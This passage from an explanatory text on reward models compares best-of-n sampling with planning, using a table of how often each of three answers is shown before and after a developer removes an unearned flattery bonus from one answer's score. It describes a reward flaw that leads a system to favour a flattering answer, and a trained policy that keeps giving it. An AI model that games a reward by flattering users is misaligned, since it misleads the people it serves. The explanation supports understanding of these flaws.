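The roles do stay separate when the system uses the reward model for every decision. Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example. The table shows what users receive under best-of-4 in the three-answer example, before and after the developer removes the unearned flattery bonus from C's score.

| Answer | Original score | Share of answers shown | Corrected score | Share of answers shown |
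|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6% | 0 | 6% |
| B | 1 | 35% | 1 | 76% |
| C | 2 | 59% | 0.5 | 18% |

The change takes effect with the next prompt, but a policy already trained on the old score would keep giving C more than half the time until the developer retrained it or filtered its answers.

Planning also separates goals from competence. A robot with a map of the maze and a reward for reaching the goal can work out its route before each move. If somebody blocks the left passage and the map is updated, the robot takes the right-hand route at once. If the owner moves the reward to another room, the robot heads there. The map and the search provide the competence, and the reward provides the goal. IPL's Q-function can also choose among proposed movements, but the owner has to retrain it to send the robot to another room.

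Even here, the separation has limits. A planner with an inaccurate model of the world will pursue the right goal badly. The scorer still has its factual errors and inherited biases, which now affect every decision directly. If the developer trains the policy to imitate the winning answers, the deployed system no longer uses the scorer, and the two roles merge again.
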